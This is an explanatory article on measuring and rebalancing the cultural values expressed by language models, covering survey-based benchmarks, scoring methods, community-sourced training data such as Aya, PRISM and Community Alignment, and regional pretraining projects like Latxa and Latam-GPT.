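# Culturally targeted data and fine-tuning to rebalance the values of language models

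## What does it mean to rebalance a model's values?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to draft letters and explain tax forms, but also ask them for advice about work, marriage and family, where societies differ over what counts as good advice. A reply to someone who wants to move abroad against her parents' wishes reflects some view of what grown children owe their parents, even if nobody at the company that built the model chose that view.

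Researchers find out whose views a model's answers resemble by giving it questions that pollsters have already asked people in many countries and comparing the answers. Cultural alignment is the usual term for how closely a model's answers match those of a named population on a given measure. The term does not imply that the model has opinions of its own. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), whose method many later studies borrow, uses "opinions" as shorthand for the views of the people behind the model, from the internet users who wrote its training text to the workers who rated its answers.

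By this measure, models trained mostly on English web text tend to resemble the publics of rich Western countries. Rebalancing means changing a model's training so that its answers come closer to those of people it has so far matched badly. That can mean shifting the default answer that every user gets, though no single default can be close to everyone's views because publics disagree. It can also mean building a regional model, which is made or adapted for one country, region or language community.

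### Where cultural data can enter training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, much of it from the web, while a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference optimization usually comes next. People, or sometimes another model, choose between two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model favour the kind of answer they chose. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on these pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a second model to predict people's choices and then uses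 its scores as a reward.

Developers can add cultural data at each of these stages. Before pretraining, they decide how much of the corpus comes from each language and region. They can also give an existing model continued pretraining, which is further next-word training on new text such as a regional corpus. For SFT, local writers can supply the example answers, or developers can turn survey responses into examples. In preference optimization, the result depends heavily on who chooses the preferred answers. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a model with mostly English pretraining data. The people who gave feedback on its helpfulness were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

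Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a common shortcut is to train a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter. Training leaves the original weights fixed and changes only a small set of added weights, and the model uses the sum of the two. Because the adapter is small and separable, each culture can have its own, and an operator can swap adapters without changing the original model. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained theirs on fewer than 1,200 examples in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

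In cultural prompting, the user or operator tells the model in the prompt which country or group to answer for, without changing its weights.

### Language, customs and values

Suppose a woman in Lucknow asks an assistant in Hindi whether to accept the match her parents have arranged. The assistant needs language skills to reply in natural Hindi, and knowledge of customs to explain how the two families usually meet and what they discuss. How much weight its advice gives to her parents' wishes against her own depends on its values. A model with excellent Hindi and a thorough knowledge of Indian weddings can still give the advice that a counsellor in Amsterdam would give. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, describe this failure as fluency in the target language combined with an "un-localized cultural logic".

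Customs and values also need different tests. A question about customs generally has a right answer, which a local person can check. Whether divorce is justifiable has no right answer, though it is possible to record how many people in a given place think it is. Didenko and colleagues divide existing tests in much the same way, into those in which a response can be wrong and those in which both options are legitimate. A developer can therefore learn little about the values in a model's advice from a high score on a quiz about festivals and table manners.

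In experiments so far, prompting a model in a people's language has at most modestly brought its answers closer to theirs. When Durmus and colleagues put their survey questions in Russian, the model's answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. Switching the language moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak it, and the gain for Gemini was tiny. However, by Czolgowski and Iyasele's account, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found a modest improvement from matching the prompt language to the country.

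A model may also have learned more about a country's values than its answers to plain questions show. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked each model to predict how a person from a given country would answer, GPT-5.4's distance from the surveyed public fell from 0.34 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch. Some of the information needed for a closer match was therefore already in the model's weights.

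### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

Most of the human survey answers used in this field come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which measures social, moral and political values. It began in 1981 and has covered nearly 100 countries (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*). Once per wave, fieldworkers interview a random, representative sample of adults in each country, using largely the same questionnaire. The seventh wave, which most recent studies of language models use, covered 66 countries and had 259 core questions.

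Even a standardized survey can differ between countries. Kazemi and colleagues had native speakers compare the translations, and in Vietnamese the statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay had become a statement about a mother who spends too much time working. Some of the difference between a model's answers and a public's may therefore come from the wording of the questions. The questionnaire used in China also lacked 18 of the questions the researchers had selected.

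The Integrated Values Survey (IVS) combines the WVS with the European Values Study. It is the usual basis for the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places societies on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much importance people attach to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

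Ten survey items fix a society's place on the map. As Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, list them, they cover:

- happiness, trust in other people and national pride
- respect for authority and willingness to sign a petition
- the importance of God in one's life
- whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable
- an index of "post-materialist" goals, such as more say in government as against order and stable prices
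- an index of whether children should learn independence or obedience

Researchers average each country's answers to the ten items and put them on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which the countries differ most, to reduce each country's ten numbers to two, which give its point on a chart. A model answers the same items, and its answers give it a point on the same chart. Researchers measure the model's misalignment with a country as the straight-line distance between their two points. Because there are only ten items, a model could match a country on all of them and differ from it on everything else.

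GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues assembled, is much broader. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS and 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The questions cover politics, religion, media, technology and ethnicity. One is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. For each question, the dataset gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option.

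### Scoring the match

Shares of this kind allow a finer comparison than a point on a map, since they show how divided a public is as well as where its average lies. The most common score comes from Santurkar and colleagues:

A = average over all questions of [ 1 − W1 / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of answer options. W1 is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one set of shares into the other, where one step is a move to the next option. The distance is largest, at N − 1, when everyone in one group picks the option at one end of the scale and everyone in the other group picks the option at the opposite end. Dividing by N − 1 therefore keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

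A survey question might have four ordered options, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Half of the people surveyed agree strongly, while the model puts most of its weight on the disagreeing options. For ordered options, W1 is easy to compute by keeping one running total of the shares for the people and another for the model, then adding up the absolute differences between the two totals at each option.

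| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Agree | 30% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Disagree | 15% | 30% | 95% | 60% | 0.35 |
| Disagree strongly | 5% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The differences sum to 1.25, so answers have to move by an average of 1.25 options. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.42, and the similarity is about 0.58.

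The Wasserstein distance is used here because it accounts for the order of the answer options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step off and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Measures that ignore order treat both models as equally wrong. The score that Durmus and colleagues used with GlobalOpinionQA, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, ignores order, so their figures are not interchangeable with Wasserstein figures.

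Researchers also need to get percentages from the model. They can read off the probability it assigns to each option, ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask it to state the percentages outright. Refusals need separate treatment because "refused" has no place on an ordered scale.

A high score for matching a group's opinions does not mean that a model behaves well. Santurkar and colleagues point out that closely matching some groups would mean matching racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They offer the score as a way to probe models and warn developers against simply maximising it.

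### The imbalance that prompted the work

In 2023 Durmus and colleagues gave the GlobalOpinionQA questions to a model from the AI company Anthropic without mentioning any country. Its answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Closest was not always close. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians picked the economy, and the model gave that option a probability of about 1%. (Models offer a narrower range of answers than people do, on this and many other questions.)

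In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, final version 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map beside 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as an average human being, and for all but the oldest they averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and almost as far from Libya and Ghana.

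The most likely cause is the training data. Kazemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo to answer 94 WVS questions as a citizen of a given country, for 21 pairs of country and language. The share of the world's websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy and 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's. The sample is small, and countries whose languages are common on the web also tend to be rich, so this correlation cannot isolate the effect of the training data. Tao and colleagues list other possible causes, including the English prompts and the values of a development team based in the United States.

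Newer models still show the skew. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map exercise in 2026 with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four built in China. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten were all in its self-expression half. Their exact coordinates are less reliable, because changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by up to 2.4 units.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models on 63 survey items in 11 languages and found that they persistently leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the model's country of origin. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with respondents from the same three countries. Of the nine pairings, the Chinese model and Chinese respondents matched worst. That model was also the smallest,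 which may explain part of the result.

"Western" is a loose label here. Japan is on one of the lists, and when Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-4-31B answer as a typical human in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, it fell in the Catholic European zone of the map rather than the Protestant one. Models consistently lean towards self-expression in the map studies, but they scatter widely on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values in both Tao and colleagues' results and Nguyen and Ahmad's.

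Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four newer models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) with survey data from 40 countries. Their map uses a different scale, so its distances are much smaller numbers than those of Tao and colleagues. When prompts named no country, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the surveyed positions. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that answered like the world average would have done better than any of the four. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Even when prompts named the country, Qwen, GPT and Claude placed countries too far towards self-expression, Qwen most and Claude least, but Gemini did not.

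Current models can describe the values of many societies fairly well when asked, but their default answers reflect a different perspective. Wedgwood and colleagues found average gaps of 0.31 to 0.37 between the models' default answers and those of the publics used for comparison, where 0 is a perfect match. Part of that gap is unavoidable because they took one answer per question, and a single answer cannot reproduce the range of views in a divided public. In the worked example above, even the best single answer would leave a gap of 0.25.

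All of these figures come from survey questions, which few users ever ask. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a parent's objection to a career. Two other models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local WVS answers, with a gap of 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than local answers.

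The comparison is rough because it compares, for example, advice on arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, and because the two models' ratings agreed only moderately. Still, it suggests that the skew extends to the replies people act on.

Users who know about the problem can name a country in the prompt, but most users will not think to do so. Developers who want a different default have to change the training, which they can do in three main ways. The first is to collect data from underrepresented communities by asking their members to write examples, answer questions or choose between replies. The second is regional pretraining, which gives a region's own text a larger share of the corpus or adds it later through continued pretraining. The third is culture-specific fine-tuning, which trains a finished model, often through a LoRA adapter, on answers that express one society's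 values.

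## How is data collected from the communities themselves?

Members of a community can write examples, choose between replies, or state what people in their society consider right. Writing examples takes the most effort, but it is the only method that produces training text mostly in the contributors' own words. The replies that people choose between are usually written by a model, and statements of values have to be turned into training examples by other people or, often now, by another model.

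### Writing questions and answers

Developers have plenty of example answers in English and few in most other languages. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, spent a year trying to fill the gap with volunteers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. On the project's website, they could write a new question and answer, improve an existing pair, or rate someone else's. They earned points on a leaderboard but were not paid. The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote about nine in ten of these, some of which other volunteers then edited. The rest are corrected pairs from older datasets, some of them machine-translated.

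The organisers encouraged people to draw on their own literature, history and customs. An Igbo speaker described the new yam festival, and Telugu speakers added as many poems as they could find in the Sathakam form, which is part of a Telugu education. A dataset translated from English would probably contain neither. But most of the example pairs that Singh and colleagues print concern facts or customs, such as the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia or the Malay dish nasi lemak. A model trained on pairs like these learns more about language and customs than about values.

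More than two-thirds of the registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Contributions were also very uneven across languages, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. One volunteer produced everything in Zulu, and another everything in Sindhi, so a model trained on the Zulu examples learns one person's idea of a good answer. Some of the gaps were due to events outside the volunteers' control. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar, the lead volunteer for Armenian left because of a conflict in Armenia, and power cuts ended some people's meetings early.

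Because writing by hand is slow, the organisers also used software to produce more examples. Contributors wrote templates, which are sentence frames with slots that turn the entries of an existing dataset into questions and answers, and a translation model translated 19 datasets into 101 languages. The Aya Collection has 513 million examples, or about 2,500 for every pair in the volunteers' dataset. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the templates came in 74 languages and, after filtering, supplied 18.9 million training examples in 51 languages. Software may therefore have produced most of the text in a given language in the larger collection.

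### Rating a model's answers

Reading four answers and picking one takes less time than writing one, and it works well for questions on which people disagree because nobody has to agree on an ideal answer first. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. After completing a survey about themselves, participants held up to six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored every reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

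Kirk and colleagues linked each score to a profile of the person who gave it and found that it matters who does the rating. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia, although rankings from small groups are noisy. In a simulation with the American participants, Kirk and colleagues had 100 randomly drawn people choose one model for everybody, then had 100 men or 100 white people choose instead. People outside the choosing group tended to end up with a model they rated lower. When only white participants chose, the average rating across the whole population was slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off.

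PRISM covers 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues describe its sample as skewed towards white, Western and educated people. Participants had to speak English, and Prolific's workers live mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues set quotas for 33 countries to counter this, but they also recruited larger samples from the United States and Britain, the only countries where Prolific could match a sample to the census. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 65% of PRISM's participants were white and over 40% came from those two countries.

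### Why people cannot choose an answer that no model offers

The choice of answers that people get to rate also limits the data, and better recruitment would not have fixed this. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith for comfort, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious participant can only pick the best of those four, and the dataset records a preference for one secular reply over another. No training method can recover a preference for a religious reply from that record, however many religious people took part.

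*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a project at Meta that measured how often it happens. To find out what people want, the project first surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample matched its adult population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language (in India, Hindi or English) and chose among four replies to each.

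For most requests, the four replies varied along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Two leaned towards opposite ends, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B. A participant's choice scored 1 if it leaned towards the secular-rational or self-expression end, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it leaned towards the traditional or survival end. Averaging these scores gave each participant a position on both axes.

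Zhang and colleagues then sent the same requests to 21 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply fell to one side or the other of the balanced reply. In English, nearly every model leaned toward both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both axes.

That number comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default reply. Participants chose that reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default reply usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two replies at one end and one at the other. With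 the default included, human scores move towards self-expression, though a significant share of people in every country still falls in the survival half. The main analysis therefore does not show that the other 59% dislike what chatbots now tell them.

Chance also accounts for some of the spread among people. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned the two axes. If those were split evenly between the axes, and an American chose the default 61% of the time, about three choices would determine that person's score on each axis. The models' scores vary less by chance because they average over many more replies. The finding that the models cluster in one corner is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 41%.

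Two other results complicate the contrast between Western models and a non-Western world. The five countries looked much alike on these everyday requests, and the large differences were between people in the same country. The models' lean also varied by language: it was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave traditional and survival-oriented replies in Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B's English introduction to a paper on Wikipedia stressed civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version mentioned saving time and removing economic barriers. Zhang and colleagues did not score how well the Hindi replies matched what Hindi speakers want, so replies that lean the other way may not be closer to their preferences.

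### Asking one model for different answers

Developers usually get candidate replies by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Each run is independent of the others. If a model gives a traditional reply with probability p, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^4

Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one. If every request were equally likely to draw a traditional reply, 15% would mean that each reply had about a 4% chance of being traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent replies to have a 60% chance of getting at least one. The real number would be higher, because some requests almost never draw a traditional reply. People won't read that many replies for each question. More randomness did not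 reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for all the replies at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes each reply with the earlier ones in its context, which makes it less likely to produce another of the same kind. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. The instruction names neither set of values, so the models could already produce such replies but did not do so by default.

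To test whether the extra variety matters for training, Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of candidate replies to the opening messages from PRISM: independent runs of Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies from Llama-3.3-70B with the new instruction. GPT-4o played a user who always prefers one kind of value, and they trained models on its choices. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and then DPO. Each figure is a win rate, which is how often GPT-4o found that the trained model's reply expressed the value more strongly than the original model's reply, so 50% means training made no difference.

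| Value that the simulated user prefers | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped only a little, and for self-expression it was worse than using one, because the models lean the same way. The new instruction helped even with the values that models already favour. A preference shows up in the data only when the replies differ, so four replies with the same leaning provide almost no information about it.

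No people took part in this experiment. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and scored the trained models. This is fair for comparing the three datasets, but it cannot establish that a traditional Brazilian or Indian user would like the results. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two axes. The range of replies still comes from the model, so any view that Llama does not produce when asked for "diverse values" is still missing. In an earlier pilot, the researchers had let about 200 people per country write their own reply when none of the options suited them. That can bring in views that a model leaves out, but it takes far more of people's time.

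### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used the method to collect real preferences. Its Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators picked the best of four replies, wrote a follow-up message, and picked again, for two to four rounds. In the first round, three replies came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. In later rounds, all four came from this sampling method. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 opening messages, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

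The annotators were less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. All instructions were in English and explanations had to be in English too, so people who knew no English could not take part. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them over video calls. Even after a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, Zhang and colleagues could balance only a subset of 2,215 people, and only on age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing education, and in the United States, 42% of the annotators had at least some graduate education.

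The choice of topics also limits the data. Llama drafted the opening messages that Meta supplied, and was instructed to avoid subjects including politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. This caution is understandable for a company releasing public data, but people in different societies disagree about several of these subjects. Annotators could raise religion, family or politics in their own messages, but fewer people then judged the same question.

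### Stating local norms

People can also tell developers directly how a model should behave. PRISM's participants each wrote a short set of instructions for an AI system. The common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, which would hardly distinguish one country from another. Asking people about their own society's values reveals more about how countries differ, and a small team can do it.

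In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) compiled 51 candidate values for Sri Lanka, partly from international surveys such as the World Values Survey (WVS). For the rest, they asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to search the internet for values associated with Sri Lankan society, and kept 15 that the surveys had not covered. They then posted a questionnaire online in Sinhala, Tamil and English for 30 days. They aimed for 385 respondents and got 205. They kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed.

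The respondents were volunteers, 162 of them Sinhalese and three Burghers, a small community of partly European descent. Muthugala and colleagues give margins of error of a few percentage points, but the formula assumes a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some of the results are hard to believe. Only 8% endorsed "anti-corruption" and 11% "democracy", while 92% endorsed "accountability". Muthugala and colleagues suspect that their questions measured these values poorly, and warn against reading the low figures as a judgment of democracy. The majority rule still removed both values from the list.

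The next steps involved few Sri Lankans. GPT-5-Mini read about 73,000 English-language news items from two Sri Lankan outlets and labelled those that seemed to involve one of the values. It then turned them into about 150,000 training examples, each with a one-sentence situation, a value, and a short explanation of why the situation supports that value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. There are no Tamil versions, although the questionnaire was available in Tamil. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 of the labels and 100 of the finished situations and mostly agreed with one another.

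Every example has to include a statement that the situation "supports" a value, so the data contains no conflicts between values. In one example, a university brings in the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation presents this as an expression of the Sri Lankan value of authority, though a student might have seen it differently. The examples also follow the survey less closely than they seem to. The list of values that Muthugala and colleagues gave to GPT-5-Mini includes peace, political freedom and cooperation, none of which reached 50% in the survey.

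They fine-tuned three small models on these examples, mixed with 50,000 general Sinhala ones, and tested them on 1,000 questions about which of two statements is justifiable. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 61% correct to 86% when all its weights were trained. Aya-Expanse-8B, a later model in Cohere's Aya series, fell from 73% to 57%. Part of Qwen's gain came from following the format, since 18% of its replies were unusable before training and none were afterwards. Gemma-4-31B scored 95% without this training. Many of the questions seem to have the same answer almost anywhere. For example, one asks whether to respond to a colleague's false rumours with a calm talk or with rumours of one's own. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken on values particular to Sri Lanka.

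### Reach, cost and who writes the text

| Project | Contributors | Pay | Main gaps | What a model or program wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 2,997 registered volunteers in 119 countries | None | Older people and women; very few writers in some languages | Little, mostly translations that volunteers corrected |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | £9 an hour | People without English; most non-Western publics | All the replies |
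| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | $28 to $90 an hour | People without English; older and less educated people | All the replies and many opening messages |
| LKValues | 205 volunteer respondents in one country | None for respondents | Small minorities; Tamil in the training data | Nearly all the training text |

Adding countries has not made these datasets representative. PRISM covers far more countries than Community Alignment, but Community Alignment probably represents Brazilian or Indian preferences better because it has hundreds of annotators in each country, most of whom worked in their own language. The YouGov survey has much better sampling than either, but it collected choices among only 60 fixed requests. All four projects in the table recruited online, which excludes the people whose views are already rarest in web text.

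Money explains some of this. PRISM's sessions averaged 70 minutes, so its participants' pay comes to roughly £16,000 in total, which a university can afford. Meta paid many more people at least twice as much per hour, and also paid for translators and quality checks. Volunteers cost less, but they give their work away, and anyone may use the Aya data commercially. Kirk and colleagues note that the people behind such data rarely share in the profits. This is one reason some groups, such as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, keep control of what their communities contribute.

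The cheapest way to get both many countries and representative samples is to reuse existing surveys and have models write preference pairs from the answers, as Agarwal and colleagues do with the IVS. The people surveyed contribute their opinions, but models write all the text. Something similar is true of PRISM and Community Alignment, where people choose among replies written by models. If every reply stereotypes the traditional Indian family, Indian annotators can only pick the least bad one, and training will make the model better at producing replies like it.

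## Does training on regional text give a model regional values?

So far, training on regional text has made models better at local languages and sometimes slightly better informed about local life, but tests of their values have mostly found no gain. Governments, universities and companies have built regional models from local newspapers, books and websites, often hoping that the models would also take on the society's outlook. Language models "encode values and worldviews", according to *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, an essay from the American think tank Brookings, so different text ought to produce different values. Regional text is also far more plentiful than ratings or survey answers, and it avoids the problem of model-written replies, because people in the region wrote it for one another, mostly before anyone thought of training a model on it.

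### From scratch or from an existing model

A developer who pretrains a model from scratch can choose every part of the corpus, but needs an enormous amount of text and computing power. The developers of Jais, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi, pretrained it from scratch and added English and computer code to the Arabic text, partly because there was too little Arabic to fill the corpus.

Smaller language communities rarely have enough text to train a model from scratch. *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) describes continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text, as the common strategy where text is scarce. The developers of Latxa, a Basque model, trained Meta's open model Llama 2 further on only 288 million words. This approach can work very well for language ability. The model card for a later version, HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct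 v2*, reports that it beats Meta's own chat model by a wide margin on Basque tests. In a public contest, it finished behind only Claude and GPT-4o.

A model built on an existing one also inherits what that model learned, and English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training data. Some developers intervene earlier in training. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese whose developers took the multilingual European model EuroLLM-9B and changed the final phase of its pretraining. The developers of SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models for Southeast Asian languages, trained their first version from scratch and built later ones on Llama and Google's Gemma.

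### Giving small languages more weight

On any of these routes, developers decide how often training draws on each language. If they draw in proportion to the size of each corpus, the model sees very little of a small language. They therefore usually raise the sizes to a power below 1:

share of language i = n_i^α / (n_1^α + n_2^α + … )

Here n_i is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the corpus of language i, and α is the power. Each language keeps its natural share when α = 1, and all languages get equal shares when α = 0.

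Suppose a corpus of 99 billion tokens and another of 1 billion are each sampled in proportion to their size raised to the power 0.3. Since 99^0.3 is about 3.97 and 1^0.3 is 1, the small corpus makes up 1 / 4.97, or about 20%, of the training data instead of 1%. Over 100 billion tokens of training, the small corpus is repeated about 20 times and about a fifth of the large one is never used.

| Power | Small corpus's share of training | Passes through the small corpus | Passes through the large corpus |
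|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |

Upweighting repeats the same text, so the model learns less from each further pass. Upweighting also magnifies whatever is peculiar about the small corpus. If most of the corpus comes from one newspaper and a translation of the Bible, the model trains on those 20 times, and they may be a poor guide to what speakers of the language think today.

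### What the extra languages cost

Developers have worried that every language they add makes a model worse at the others (the "curse of multilinguality"). In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 1.1 and 3 billion weights on controlled mixtures of languages. They measured loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) and scores on standard benchmarks. Where they upweighted small languages, they sampled each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to a power of about 0.3.

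In one experiment with 30 languages, researchers fixed the total training data at 100 billion tokens and varied the share of English. Loss in the other languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the mixture, then rose. When the researchers held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, loss in those languages did not rise even when English made up 60% of the mixture. The amount of text in a language therefore mattered more than its share.

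In the next experiment, English stayed at 40% of a 100-billion-token mixture while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When those languages were in their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them, though this is a mild test because the smallest languages contribute so little text. When small languages were upweighted, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. Upweighting also lowered English benchmark scores by 5 to 8 points at every number of languages, a surprisingly large difference given how close the losses were.

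These results are somewhat encouraging for regional developers, because training on local text and English together need not badly harm a model's ability in either language. For Slavic languages, Foroutan and colleagues got the best results from a mixture with large shares of both English and Russian. The best mixture for Ukrainian may therefore be mostly English and Russian text. But the experiments measured only language ability and benchmark performance, so they don't show whose values a model trained on that mixture would express.

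### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates, is the most prominent recent attempt at a regional model. Its promoters estimate that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure para el desarrollo de Latam* (2026). CENIA released the finished model's weights on June 1, 2026.

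Press reports disagree about the size of the Latam-GPT project. Its model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on about 297 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning in Spanish, Portuguese and English followed. More than 75 institutions helped gather text from 20 countries, on subjects including food, festivals, mythology, politics, economics and medicine. Before the launch, Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reported that the material included books, Wikipedia entries and texts from libraries and universities, most of it from Brazil and Mexico.

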